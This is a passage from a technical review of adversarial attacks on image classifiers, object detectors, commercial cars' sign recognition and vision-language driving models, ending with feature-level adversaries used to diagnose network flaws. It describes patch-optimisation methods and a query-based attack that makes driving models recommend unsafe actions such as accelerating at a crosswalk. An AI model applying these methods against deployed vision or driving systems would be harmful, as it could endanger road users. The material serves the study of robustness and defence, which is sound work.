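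Salience can explain why a network stops classifying the image as a banana, but not why a network that the attacker never used classifies it as a toaster. For its target label to transfer to other networks, a patch must be salient, and the networks must also share some sensitivity to the same evidence for that label. A patch that only causes errors needs much less, as in Pintor and colleagues' results on adversarially trained networks.

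As with universal perturbations, the networks' shared sensitivity could be to textures or colour contrasts rather than to anything as rich as a concept of a toaster. Comparing the patch with the toaster picture doesn't settle this, because the two differ in colour and contrast as well as in how much they raise the networks' "toaster" score.

Brown and colleagues also predicted from the salience account that an object detector would detect a toaster patch as one more toaster, without changing its detections in the rest of the scene. A detector gives a label and location for each object it finds, so the objects don't have to compete for a single label.

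Lee and Kolter seem to refute this. They made a patch that suppressed nearly all detections by YOLOv3, a widely used detector, even of objects far from the patch. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. A patch covering about 4% to 8% of the image at a random position lowered the score from 40.9 to 7.2 at the confidence threshold normally used for real-time detection.

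But Lee and Kolter trained their patch to maximise the detector's total error, whereas Brown and colleagues' prediction was about a patch aimed at one label. *DPatch* (2018) is a closer test, since its method trains a patch to be more salient than the other objects and to be detected as a chosen class. When Lee and Kolter restricted that method to colours an image can contain, the detector often recognised the patch with high confidence and still found other objects. The score fell only to 26.8, and they considered the patch marginally more effective than a random image. This roughly fits Brown and colleagues' prediction.

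Together, the two results suggest that a patch's effect depends heavily on what the attacker optimised. Competition for a single label can't explain Lee and Kolter's patch, because objects in a detector don't compete for one label. A looser form of salience might explain it, since the patch attracted most of the boxes the detector proposed as possible objects. The patch also contained zebra-like stripes, which Lee and Kolter took to be especially salient to the detector. Printed feature-level adversaries, covered in a later section, use such recognisable patterns much more deliberately.

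Lee and Kolter also printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam. It suppressed detections in real time, but had less influence on objects further away and failed on some that the detector was very confident about.

*PatchGuard* (2020) proposes a defence for classifiers in which each internal feature depends on only a small region of the image. A patch can corrupt only a few features in such a network, so to change the label it has to be salient, in the precise sense of pushing those features to abnormally high values. The defence looks for a region with such values and masks it. In most classifiers, features aren't limited to small regions, so a patch could also fool them with moderate changes to many features.

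### Tests on commercial cars

Attacks on road-sign recognition are a harder test of transfer because manufacturers don't publish their networks. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. The result doesn't show how common the weakness was.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks use stickers on a sign to stop the car's system from detecting it. Unlike the toaster patch, each pattern is made for one type of sign, so it has to work across viewing conditions and networks, but not on arbitrary objects.

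Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks, since none had public code, and made each one twice, once with the detector YOLOv5 and once with Faster R-CNN. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both. This gave 30 combinations of attack, source detector, car and sign. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

Two of the 30 combinations worked, both on all three drives. RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLOv5 each hid the stop sign from the car that recognised both kinds of sign. Neither worked when made on the other detector, and no attack hid a speed-limit sign from any car. FTE failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported success on an unnamed commercial vehicle. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between networks in the original papers.

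The two successes show that a patch made on a public detector can reliably fool a closed commercial system. The 28 failures are strong evidence that commercial systems do not all share a weakness these attacks can exploit. Three drives per combination are too few to measure a small success rate, but enough to show that the attacks are far less dependable than the published figures suggest.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to memory. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. In such cars, an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once, but one that hides a real sign has to work at every moment when the system could detect it, because a single detection puts the sign in memory.

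Suppose the car has *m* separate chances to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds with probability *f* at each. If the chances are independent:

Success at hiding a sign = f^m

Success at making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f)^m

With five chances and *f* = 0.5, the attacker hides a real sign about 3% of the time and makes a false one appear about 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to the three hiding attacks, using six research detectors that had not been used to make the attacks. The average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. The true fall may be smaller, because the chances aren't independent. A patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, when the view is almost the same.

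The low speed may also have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and less than four seconds at 30 mph, so a slow approach gives the system about six times as long to detect the sign.

However, memory can't explain which cars resisted the attacks, because the only car without it resisted all of them and the only car fooled by any of them had it. Some of the difference must come from the recognition networks themselves or from how each system uses their output, neither of which Wang and colleagues could inspect.

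Changing the viewpoint can also weaken printed patches. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) tested them in desert scenes against detectors trained on aerial and satellite images, and found that successful attacks were far harder to achieve than under the conditions of earlier work.

### Patches against driving models that use language

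*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports much higher transfer between models of a different kind. It covers Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, which take in camera images and describe in words what the driver should do. All the tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator, with patches on a simulated bus shelter beside a crosswalk and billboard beside a highway.

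The attack used no gradients. It made small random changes to a patch, queried the model to see which changes brought its answer closer to an unsafe sentence, and updated the patch accordingly, using about 6,000 queries. In the crosswalk scene, the unsafe sentence was an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear. The numbers below show the percentage of recommendations in that scene that were unsafe.

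| Patch made for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

The study defines the transfer rate as a patch's success rate on the target model divided by its success rate on the source model, and reports rates of 73% to 91% for this scene and slightly higher ones for the highway. The reported 85% rate from LeapVAD to OmniDrive doesn't fit this definition. The LeapVAD patch fooled OmniDrive 72.1% of the time and LeapVAD itself 71.7% of the time, so the rate should be about 101%. The highway results contain the same error. A single patch made for all three models succeeded 63.5% to 69.8% of the time.

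The study concludes that similar image encoders are the main reason for the transfer, because Dolphins and LeapVAD both use CLIP-based encoders and it reports that patches transfer better between them. The table doesn't support this. Patches succeeded more often between LeapVAD and OmniDrive, in both directions, than between LeapVAD and Dolphins, and the same was true on the highway. These differences are only a few percentage points, and each figure comes from five simulated drives, so they don't support the opposite conclusion either. High transfer isn't a general property of driving systems, since perturbations don't transfer between some driving planners.

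The simulated distortions were also mild. The search allowed for brightness changes of 10% and shifts of five pixels, whereas Athalye and colleagues designed their printed objects for light between half and twice the normal level. A companion study by the same group, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), lists tests with physical displays as future work.

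The companion study also provides some evidence about salience. Without a patch, the three models recommended the unsafe action in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. With a patch at the crosswalk, Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 21.2% of frames instead of 92.3%, as one would expect if the patch drew the model's attention away from the person. On the highway, though, OmniDrive still mentioned the concrete barrier in 58.3% of frames and recommended turning towards it in 75.6%. These figures add up to 133.9%, so it did both in at least a third of frames. In those frames the patch changed the recommendation even though the model still mentioned the barrier, which distraction alone doesn't explain well.

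Fernandez and colleagues compared the patches only with scenes that had no patch. Testing an ordinary advertisement of the same size and brightness would have separated the effect of the optimised pattern from that of having something conspicuous at the roadside.

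## Whether universal perturbations are features or noise

A universal perturbation could fool a network by obscuring the evidence in a photograph or by adding evidence for a wrong label. The difference matters for transfer, because two networks that respond to a pattern as evidence for the same class have more in common than two that merely fail to recognize what is in the photograph. The dominant labels of the 2017 perturbations suggest that those perturbations add evidence, but the experiment that shaped this debate used perturbations made for single images.

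### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that small perturbations work because they alter patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

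E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature correlates with the correct label on unmodified images, but an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation within the allowed perturbation. Suppose a feature averages 0.3 on cats and −0.3 on dogs, so positive values indicate a cat. If the attacker can shift it by only 0.1, it still indicates the right label on average. If the attacker can shift it by 0.5, cats average −0.2 and dogs 0.2, so it indicates the wrong label on average. Standard training rewards accuracy on unmodified images, so it doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones.

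To test whether networks rely on non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues took a training image, say of a dog, picked another class such as "cat", and perturbed the image slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat. They labeled the result "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set. To a person, the new set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They then trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

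One version used a randomly chosen wrong label for each image. The other used a fixed rule, so that every image of a dog, for example, received the same wrong label. The fixed rule is a harder test because it makes the visible objects misleading. A network that learned what dogs look like from this set would mislabel every clean image of a dog.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean images from a subset of ImageNet |
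|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the fixed-rule set, only the perturbations connected the images labelled "cat" with images of real cats, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that images of real cats also have.

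This would explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. If non-robust features belong to the data, networks trained on different samples of that data will tend to learn similar ones, and a perturbation that reverses them in one network will reverse them in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule set made with ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from it were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples, as the explanation predicts. With only five architectures, though, the correlation could also reflect some other resemblance to ResNet-50.

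### Leaks, copies and bugs

The random-label result is weaker evidence for non-robust features than it looks, because a perturbation towards "cat" can also make a picture very slightly more cat-like in robust ways. When the labels are otherwise random, a network can learn from that change. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier using only ten robust features. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 23.5% after training on the random-label set, but 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-rule set. The case for non-robust features therefore rests mainly on the fixed-rule set.

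Eric Wallace raised another objection, that the new network might just be copying the old one through the labels the old one assigned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the new network can't be copying weights, because the effect appears across architectures. They argued that if it copies the old network's features, this is what they had hypothesized, because copied features would help on clean images only if they were useful there.

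Some adversarial perturbations lack useful features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made perturbations that lower one network's loss for a wrong label and the average loss of ten other networks for the correct label. With an l2 limit, these fooled the attacked network 99.3% of the time but transferred to a freshly trained one only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary perturbations. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network scored 2.8% on clean images, compared with 33.2% with ordinary perturbations. It had learned to match the visible objects to the wrong labels, and agreed with the shifted labels 70.8% of the time.

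Engstrom and colleagues had not claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful features. They took this result as support for their account of transfer, because the perturbations that taught a new network nothing also failed to fool one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead proposes superposition as the cause of adversarial examples, which a later section covers.

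Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful to other kinds of model. They started from noise and altered it until a supervised network's last hidden layer responded as it would to a real photograph. The resulting images looked like noise but contained the features that the network used. On Tiny-ImageNet, supervised training on these images reached 64.5% of the accuracy that it reaches on real photographs. The internal features of a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, reached only 14.1% of the corresponding accuracy. Images made in the same way from an adversarially trained supervised network reached 88.0% with supervised training and 86.1% with the diffusion model, so taking the features from a supervised network doesn't by itself explain the drop.

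Li and colleagues describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one training method. They also report that adversarial examples hardly transfer between networks trained by different methods. If they are right, shared non-robust features may explain transfer between two ImageNet classifiers, but not between networks trained differently.

### When the photograph acts like noise

None of these experiments used a universal perturbation. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) asked how much a photograph and a universal perturbation each contribute to a network's output when added together. They gave VGG-19 the photograph alone, the perturbation alone and the sum, and recorded the 1,000 class scores before the softmax each time. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores for the sum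 and the scores for each part. A correlation of 1 means the two lists of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Adding two ordinary photographs together shows how the measure works. In one example, the network's scores for the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with its scores for one photograph and 0.19 with its scores for the other, and it labelled both the sum and the first photograph "wood rabbit". Zhang and colleagues tried 1,000 pairs. The sum received the same label as one of its two photographs in 445 cases, and in 96% of those, the photograph with the matching label was also the one with the higher correlation.

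Zhang and colleagues next added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale. The scores for the noisy photograph still had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the clean one. They then added a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", which changed no value by more than 10. The scores for the perturbed photograph had a correlation close to 0 with those for the clean photograph and a much higher one with those for the perturbation alone. Because the photograph now contributed about as little to the scores as the noise had before, they conclude that the perturbation carries the dominant feature and the photograph acts like noise. An untargeted perturbation also dominated the photograph, but less strongly.

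Part of this follows from the attack's success, since a network that labels the sum "sea lion" can't still be giving its highest score to the photograph's original class. But not every successful attack shows the whole pattern. Zhang and colleagues also made "sea lion" perturbations specifically for the single photograph. These changed the label too, yet the scores for the sum were only weakly correlated with those for the perturbation alone, and the photograph still seemed to contribute more. Such a perturbation provides evidence for "sea lion" only in combination with its photograph. The main comparison uses one photograph and one network, with further examples in a supplement, so it is better at illustrating the difference than at showing how common it is.

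If photographs are only a noisy background, an attacker shouldn't need the ones the network learned from. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making targeted perturbations with photographs from other collections. Their loss acts only on the target class's score, raising it until it exceeds the highest other score by a set margin. Averaged over eight target classes, perturbations made with ImageNet photographs produced the target label on 48.6% to 75.0% of test images, depending on which of five networks they attacked. Perturbations made with COCO or VOC, two collections for object detection, came within three percentage points of these rates on every network. Those collections show many of the same kinds of object as ImageNet, so Places365, a collection of scenes, is a harder test. With Places365, the rates were at most about seven points lower than with ImageNet.

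Plain white images and Gaussian noise worked less well as backgrounds than photographs did, so the photographs are not literally noise. The search seems to need backgrounds with the structure of real photographs, but not any particular objects in them.

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the same dominance inside the network. They used softmax to turn each layer's activations into probabilities and calculated their entropy, which is high when many units respond about equally and low when a few dominate. With four units, equal probabilities of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39, while one unit at 0.97 and three at 0.01 give 0.17.

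In early layers, clean and perturbed photographs had similar entropy. In deep layers, the perturbed photographs had much lower entropy than the clean ones, and it closely tracked the entropy of the perturbation alone. Sun and colleagues report similar results on seven convolutional networks, including ones trained on satellite images and pictures of sign language. This extends the dominance result well beyond VGG-19 and shows that the perturbation comes to dominate late in the network. But they used Zhang and colleagues' attack, so the result may not hold for universal perturbations made in other ways, and tests on convolutional networks provide little evidence about vision transformers. Low entropy could also accompany any confident prediction. Measuring single-image perturbations that produce the same label with equal confidence would show whether the drop is specific to universal ones.

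### Patterns that work in pieces and after a shift

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared universal and single-image perturbations more directly. They made both kinds using projected gradient descent, with chosen target classes and the same size limit, so the two kinds differed mainly in how many images each perturbation was made for. Most of their tests used ResNet-18 and ImageNet-M10, which groups 60 ImageNet categories into ten broad classes such as bird, feline and truck.

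When magnified, the single-image perturbations looked meaningless, but the universal ones contained recognisable fragments: the heads of dogs, cats and birds, the outlines of cars, and mushrooms. To find out whether the network responded to these fragments or to something else in the pattern, Park and colleagues cut 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels from a perturbation and tested each one alone. For perturbations with an l2 limit, they first scaled the squares to the same norm so that none had an advantage from being stronger. The squares that most often produced the target label also looked most like the target. The researchers call this semantic locality. The weak point is that they judged the resemblance by eye.

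They also tested spatial invariance, meaning whether a perturbation still works after being shifted sideways or up and down. Single-image perturbations shifted by more than eight pixels produced the target label no more often than chance (10% with ten classes). Universal perturbations still worked to a considerable extent after much larger shifts.

Park and colleagues show that universality nearly guarantees spatial invariance, so a pattern that still works when shifted need not depict something like a bird, which stays recognisable wherever it appears in the picture. A universal perturbation works on most photographs, including one shifted ten pixels to the right. Shifting that photograph and the perturbation together ten pixels back to the left doesn't change the network's answer if the network mostly ignores position. The photograph is then back in its original place but the perturbation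 has moved, so the shifted perturbation must work on the original photograph too. This argument doesn't depend on what the pattern looks like. Semantic locality is better evidence of recognisable content, because the definition of a universal perturbation doesn't require it.

The shifts do help explain why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2017 that five perturbations for GoogLeNet were nearly orthogonal, which the team took as a sign of diversity. Park and colleagues doubt that inner products between pixel values are the right measure. When they made several perturbations for the same class, they looked alike, and a penalty meant to make them differ mostly rearranged the same motifs. Two patterns with a cat's head in different places can have an inner product near zero while giving the network much the same evidence.

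### How much a new network can learn

Park and colleagues ran the random-label version of the relabelling experiment with universal perturbations instead of single-image ones, and the new networks learned far less. The opposite might be expected if universal perturbations contain recognisable pieces of birds and trucks, since single-image perturbations look like static.

| Dataset and limit | Accuracy after training on single-image perturbations | Accuracy after training on universal perturbations |
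|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10, l2 limit | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet-M10, l-infinity limit | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 limit | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Both datasets have ten classes, so the universal perturbations taught the new networks something, but not much.

Repetition seems to explain little of the accuracy gap between training on universal and single-image perturbations. Park and colleagues used one universal perturbation for a whole batch of images, so a network could have memorised a few repeated patterns without learning anything about birds, but using more distinct perturbations raised the accuracy only marginally. They also kept only the images on which the universal perturbation had worked and reduced the single-image training set to match, so neither failed attacks nor the amount of data explains the gap.

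The accuracy falls as a perturbation has to work on more images. It was 74.5% for perturbations made on one image, 57.1% for two, 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256. Having to work on several images seems to change what kind of pattern the search finds, rather than just giving each image a smaller share of the permitted change. Single-image perturbations with half the size limit gave 76.6%, far above the 57.1% for two images at the full limit. Drawing all the images from one class barely helped, with an accuracy of 23.9%.

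Recognisable shapes became obvious only in perturbations made using about 64 or more images, and most of the learnable signal had gone by then. So the shapes can't have replaced the signal at 16 images, and the two changes may have different causes.

With accuracies this low, leakage from robust features is a serious concern. Park and colleagues repeated the test under the l-infinity limit, with a fixed rule for assigning the wrong labels, and accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%, still well above 10%. They also trained linear classifiers on the features of existing networks, using the universally perturbed images and their random labels. Accuracy on clean images was 36.9% with features from an ordinary network and 22.3% with features from an adversarially trained one. Leakage may therefore account for a good part of the signal, though not all of it.

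The 36.9% also shows that the 26.5% understates what the perturbations contain, because an ordinary network's existing features recovered more from the same images than a new network did by learning from scratch. The relabelling test measures how much a network learns under particular training conditions, so its result is a lower bound on the useful signal.

Park and colleagues amplified a universal "bird" perturbation and found that it had no effect on an adversarially trained network at any strength they tried. That network relies mostly on robust features, so the faint bird's head in the perturbation must work through non-robust ones. At least some non-robust features therefore seem to be faint versions of things people recognise, although Ilyas and colleagues had described such features as incomprehensible to people.

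### Which claims are compatible

Zhang and colleagues find that universal perturbations are features and that single-image perturbations resemble noise, while Park and colleagues find that single-image perturbations contain far more useful features than universal ones. These findings seem to conflict because the two groups define "feature" differently. Zhang and colleagues use the word for anything that draws a strong response from one particular network, regardless of the photograph behind it. Park and colleagues follow Ilyas and colleagues in using it for a pattern that is associated with a class in real photographs, and they measure such features by what a new network can learn.

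A pattern can easily trigger a class on most images and still be of little use for recognising real members of that class. One exaggerated beak might trigger the "bird" response on almost any background, but a network that learns to look for that beak will recognise only a few real birds. A perturbation made for a single image can adjust whichever faint cues suit that image, and over thousands of images these cues could cover much of what distinguishes birds from trucks. This would explain both sets of results, but it is still a guess, because neither group counted the cues that each kind of perturbation uses.

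Single-image perturbations are noise-like, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, only in isolation. They can still contain features, since a new network could not reach 74.5% by learning from noise. Zhang and colleagues partly anticipate this when they say that such perturbations form features together with the image. Park and colleagues regard the dominance analysis as complementary to their own work and consistent with spatial invariance.

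The evidence seems to conflict on whether universal perturbations transfer better than single-image ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that they do. Park and colleagues found the opposite for every target class, both on a second ResNet-18 and on VGG-16, after excluding images on which the attack had already failed on the source model. But they counted a transfer as successful only when the target model gave the attacker's chosen label. Both findings can be right if universal perturbations are more likely than single-image ones to cause some error in another network, but less likely to cause the specific error the attacker chose.

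Zhang and colleagues' own transfer results show this pattern. Their "sea lion" perturbation for ResNet-152 made that network label 70.2% of images "sea lion", but the rate was at most 1.6% on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They still report fooling rates of 42% to 55% on those four networks, although it is unclear from their definition whether these rates include images the networks already misclassified. The only substantial targeted transfer was between the two VGG networks, at 44.5% from VGG-19 to VGG-16 and 13.7% in the other direction.

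This limits how far Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer extends to universal perturbations. If the other networks had all learned the non-robust features for "sea lion" that dominate in ResNet-152, they should have answered "sea lion" much more often. The networks may share something less specific, such as the sensitivity to false edges that Khrulkov and Oseledets proposed. The pattern might also act as a feature in the other networks, but for a different class. Each network's wrong answers would then cluster on its own label, but we can't check this because the published results give only the rates of errors and of "sea lion" answers.

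## Recognisable adversarial features as a tool for finding flaws

Park and colleagues found fragments of birds and cars in universal perturbations only after magnifying them, and had not set out to produce them. An attacker making a feature-level adversary aims for a recognisable pattern from the start. A person who can describe the pattern can predict which ordinary objects will make the network fail, then test the prediction with photographs of those objects.

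Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman made patterns of this kind for ImageNet classifiers in *One Thing to Fool Them All* (2021), revised in 2022 as *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools*. In one demonstration, they placed a small printed picture of a crane next to a pair of sunglasses, and a ResNet-50 classified the photograph of the scene as a pufferfish.

### Perturbing an image generator

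An image generator is a network that turns random numbers into a picture. Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, which was trained to draw ImageNet categories against a second network, the discriminator, which learned to tell generated pictures from real photographs. The generator builds each picture over several layers, and changing the activations of an inner layer alters shapes, colours and textures over a wide area, whereas changing a number in the finished picture alters only one pixel. The remaining layers have learned to produce only the kinds of things found in photographs, so the result tends to look like an object or a material rather than static.

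To make a patch, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the activations of one generator layer and runs the remaining layers to produce an image. The attacker averages the loss over photographs, positions and random distortions, as Brown and colleagues did for their toaster patch. The distortions here include blur, noise and colour changes. Brown and colleagues adjusted the patch's pixels directly, whereas this method adjusts δ by backpropagating the loss through both the classifier and the generator, with the weights of both networks fixed.

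Casper and colleagues also made two kinds of attack without a square patch. A region attack replaces a block covering an eighth of one layer's activations, so the new feature blends into a generated scene. A generalised patch attack cuts out the tenth of the pixels that a region attack changed most and pastes this irregular shape into other images.

### What the loss rewards

The search minimises the following over δ:

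E over x, t and l of [ L_xent( C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y ) + L_reg( A(x, δ, t, l) ) ]

Here x is a photograph, t a distortion, l a location and A the operation that produces the altered image. C is the classifier under attack and y is the target class. The cross-entropy L_xent is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y, so minimising it makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label. The second part holds the disguise terms:

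L_reg(a) = L_logistic[ D(P(a)) ] + H[ C′(P(a)) ] − L_xent[ C′(P(a)), y ] + …

P(a) is the patch, cut out of the altered image a and resized. D is the discriminator, and C′ is an auxiliary classifier, separate from the one under attack. The discriminator's loss is high when D classifies the patch as artificial, so minimising this loss makes the patch look real. Minimising H, the entropy of the auxiliary classifier's probabilities, makes the patch look like some class, which the attacker does not specify. The cross-entropy for the target class has a minus sign, so the search increases it, which keeps the patch from looking like the target class.

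Suppose the target is "pufferfish" and the auxiliary classifier gives a patch a probability of 0.5 for that class, so the last term is −0.7. If the search changes the patch until the probability is 0.01, the term falls to −4.6, which is a large gain for the attacker. The dots stand for smaller penalties, including one on differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages static.

Casper and colleagues used two adversarially trained ResNet-50s as the auxiliary classifier because they found the resulting patches easier to interpret. One would expect this from networks that rely mostly on robust features.

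The loss favours a patch that one classifier labels a pufferfish when it is in a scene and another classifier labels as something else when it is alone. A single network can also classify a patch both ways. The attacked ResNet-50 classified the crane patch as a crane when it filled the whole image, but as a pufferfish when it was small and part of a scene. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the patch's colours and markings look somewhat like a pufferfish's, and suggest that the finer, crane-like details matter less at a small size. The resemblance makes the disguise incomplete, and people find it much easier to see once they know that the target is a pufferfish.

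### How well the patches work

To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers compared seven variants, including the full method, a version without the discriminator's term, a version with the generator but no disguise terms, and pixel-level patches like those of Brown and colleagues. They collected 250 successfully disguised attacks for each variant and tested each attack on 100 source images. As a baseline, they pasted in natural images as patches, which gave the target class a mean confidence of 0.0024, little more than the 0.001 expected from an even split across 1,000 categories. Covering part of a photograph with an ordinary picture therefore can't explain why the optimised patches work.

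The patches from the full method and from the version without the discriminator's term scored as the most realistic. The score was how confidently another network, Inception-v3, could label them, which was only a stand-in for human judgement. Removing the discriminator's term, which is meant to make patches look real, made little difference to this score, so the generator probably provides most of the realism.

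An earlier round of tests used 200 feature-level patches with all the disguise terms and 200 pixel-level patches, each covering a sixteenth of the image. The feature-level patches gave the target class a higher confidence on average, despite the disguise terms. The researchers then made another 100 patches of each kind, printed the best ten from each group and photographed every printed patch next to nine household objects in turn, such as a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The pixel-level patches did better in print, with a mean confidence in the target class of 0.474, compared with 0.312 for the feature-level patches. The standard deviations were 0.423 and 0.318, so many photographs must have been far from the average. The researchers did not test the difference for significance, because the 90 photographs in each group show the same ten patches and aren't independent.

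Training a network on feature-level adversaries can make it more resistant to them. For each of five pairs of similar classes, such as lion and tiger, Casper and colleagues trained the network on 1,024 images, half of them with adversarial features. Its accuracy at telling the two classes apart rose by 42 percentage points on average, and by 60 for patches. Choosing between two classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000, so the gain may be smaller in ordinary use.

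### From a pattern to a prediction

A feature-level adversary is an attack that people can describe. To use it for diagnosis, the researchers dropped the disguise terms and looked for patterns that make the network mistake one class for another. Some patterns were reasonable, such as barber's-pole stripes for "barbershop". They also found that the network associated a particular skin colour with "bikini".

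In their best-known example, the researchers made adversarial features that turn "bee" into "fly". The features contained coloured circles that reminded them of a traffic light, so they pasted a natural picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's label for the photograph changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%.

Pasting in the traffic light is a copy/paste attack, and it tests whether the circles help to fool the network. An optimised pattern can contain both circles that people notice and details that they don't, so its success doesn't show which of the two was responsible. A natural picture of a traffic light has the circles, but nobody has tuned its pixels against the classifier. If only the unnoticed details mattered, the traffic light would have had no effect.

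However, the test can't show which property of the traffic light matters. It could be the circles, the colours, the dark casing or a combination of these. The network's confidence in the bee label was also only 55% to begin with. Pasting in other objects of the same size and colours would narrow down the explanation.

It is also hard to judge how often such predictions fail, because the 2021 paper and its revision give no overall rate. The researchers tried up to ten natural patches per attack, then showed the six source photographs, out of 50, on which the pasted object had most raised confidence in the target class. The examples show that some predictions are correct, but they were chosen from the most favourable results.

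The approach builds on *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), which mapped the features that the InceptionV1 network had learned. By comparing the features that favour one class with those that favour another, Carter and colleagues found objects that could make the network switch between the two when pasted into photographs. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* presents the maps as a way to identify weaknesses and investigate failures.

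Casper and colleagues imitated this earlier approach by generating images that strongly activate "bee" or "fly" alone. They saw little sign of traffic lights in the images for "fly". Similarly, a blue object caused an Indian elephant to be classified as an African one, yet the images for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". They suggest that these features count as evidence for the target only when the source object is also present. Coloured circles may help change the classification from bee to fly without being typical of flies. This flaw is narrower than the one a universal perturbation exploits, because the pasted object only has to work on most photographs of bees, rather than on most photographs of any subject.

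### Searching for natural features automatically

A person had to look at the bee patterns, think of a traffic light and find a picture of one. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) replaced these steps with a search, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings).

The search first makes 30 synthetic patches that turn a source class into a target class and keeps the ten most effective. It then passes these patches and about a quarter of a million natural images through the attacked network and records the activations in the layer before the class scores. From the natural images, it selects the 300 whose activations point in the most similar direction to those of a synthetic patch. It leaves out any image for which the network ranks the target class among its top ten predictions, because an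 image that shows the target would not reveal a flaw. If a picture of a fly is pasted next to a bee, for example, the network can reasonably answer "fly". Finally, the search tries all 300 images on 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that raise the target's confidence most.

Not every activation matters equally in the comparison. Each one gets a weight based on how consistent it is across the synthetic patches:

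weight = 1 − (standard deviation / mean), or 0 if this is negative

An activation that averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75. One whose standard deviation exceeds its mean gets no weight, since the synthetic patches evidently don't depend on it. The search also gives more weight to the synthetic patches that fooled the network most.

Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on a ResNet-18. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they tried to push the network towards the five classes it most often confused with that class, which gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 natural patches. Many of the results are easy to describe. Patches showing cats made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, and patches showing young children made it mistake bicycles built for two for tricycles. The researchers attribute both to bias in the training photographs. In stranger cases, black and white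 birds pushed the network towards "killer whale", parallel lines towards "spatula", and red or orange cars towards "fiddler crab". The researchers suspect that the network represents the patch and the class in each of these cases in nearly the same way.

The success rate of a patch is the share of source photographs labelled as the target with the patch, minus the share labelled that way without it. Of the 50,000 natural patches, 3,451 (6.9%) reached a success rate of at least 50%. The best patch for each source-target pair reached that rate in 963 of 5,000 pairs (19.3%). In all but one of the pairs, at least one patch fooled the network on at least one photograph, but this is a very weak test because each pair had ten patches and 50 photographs.

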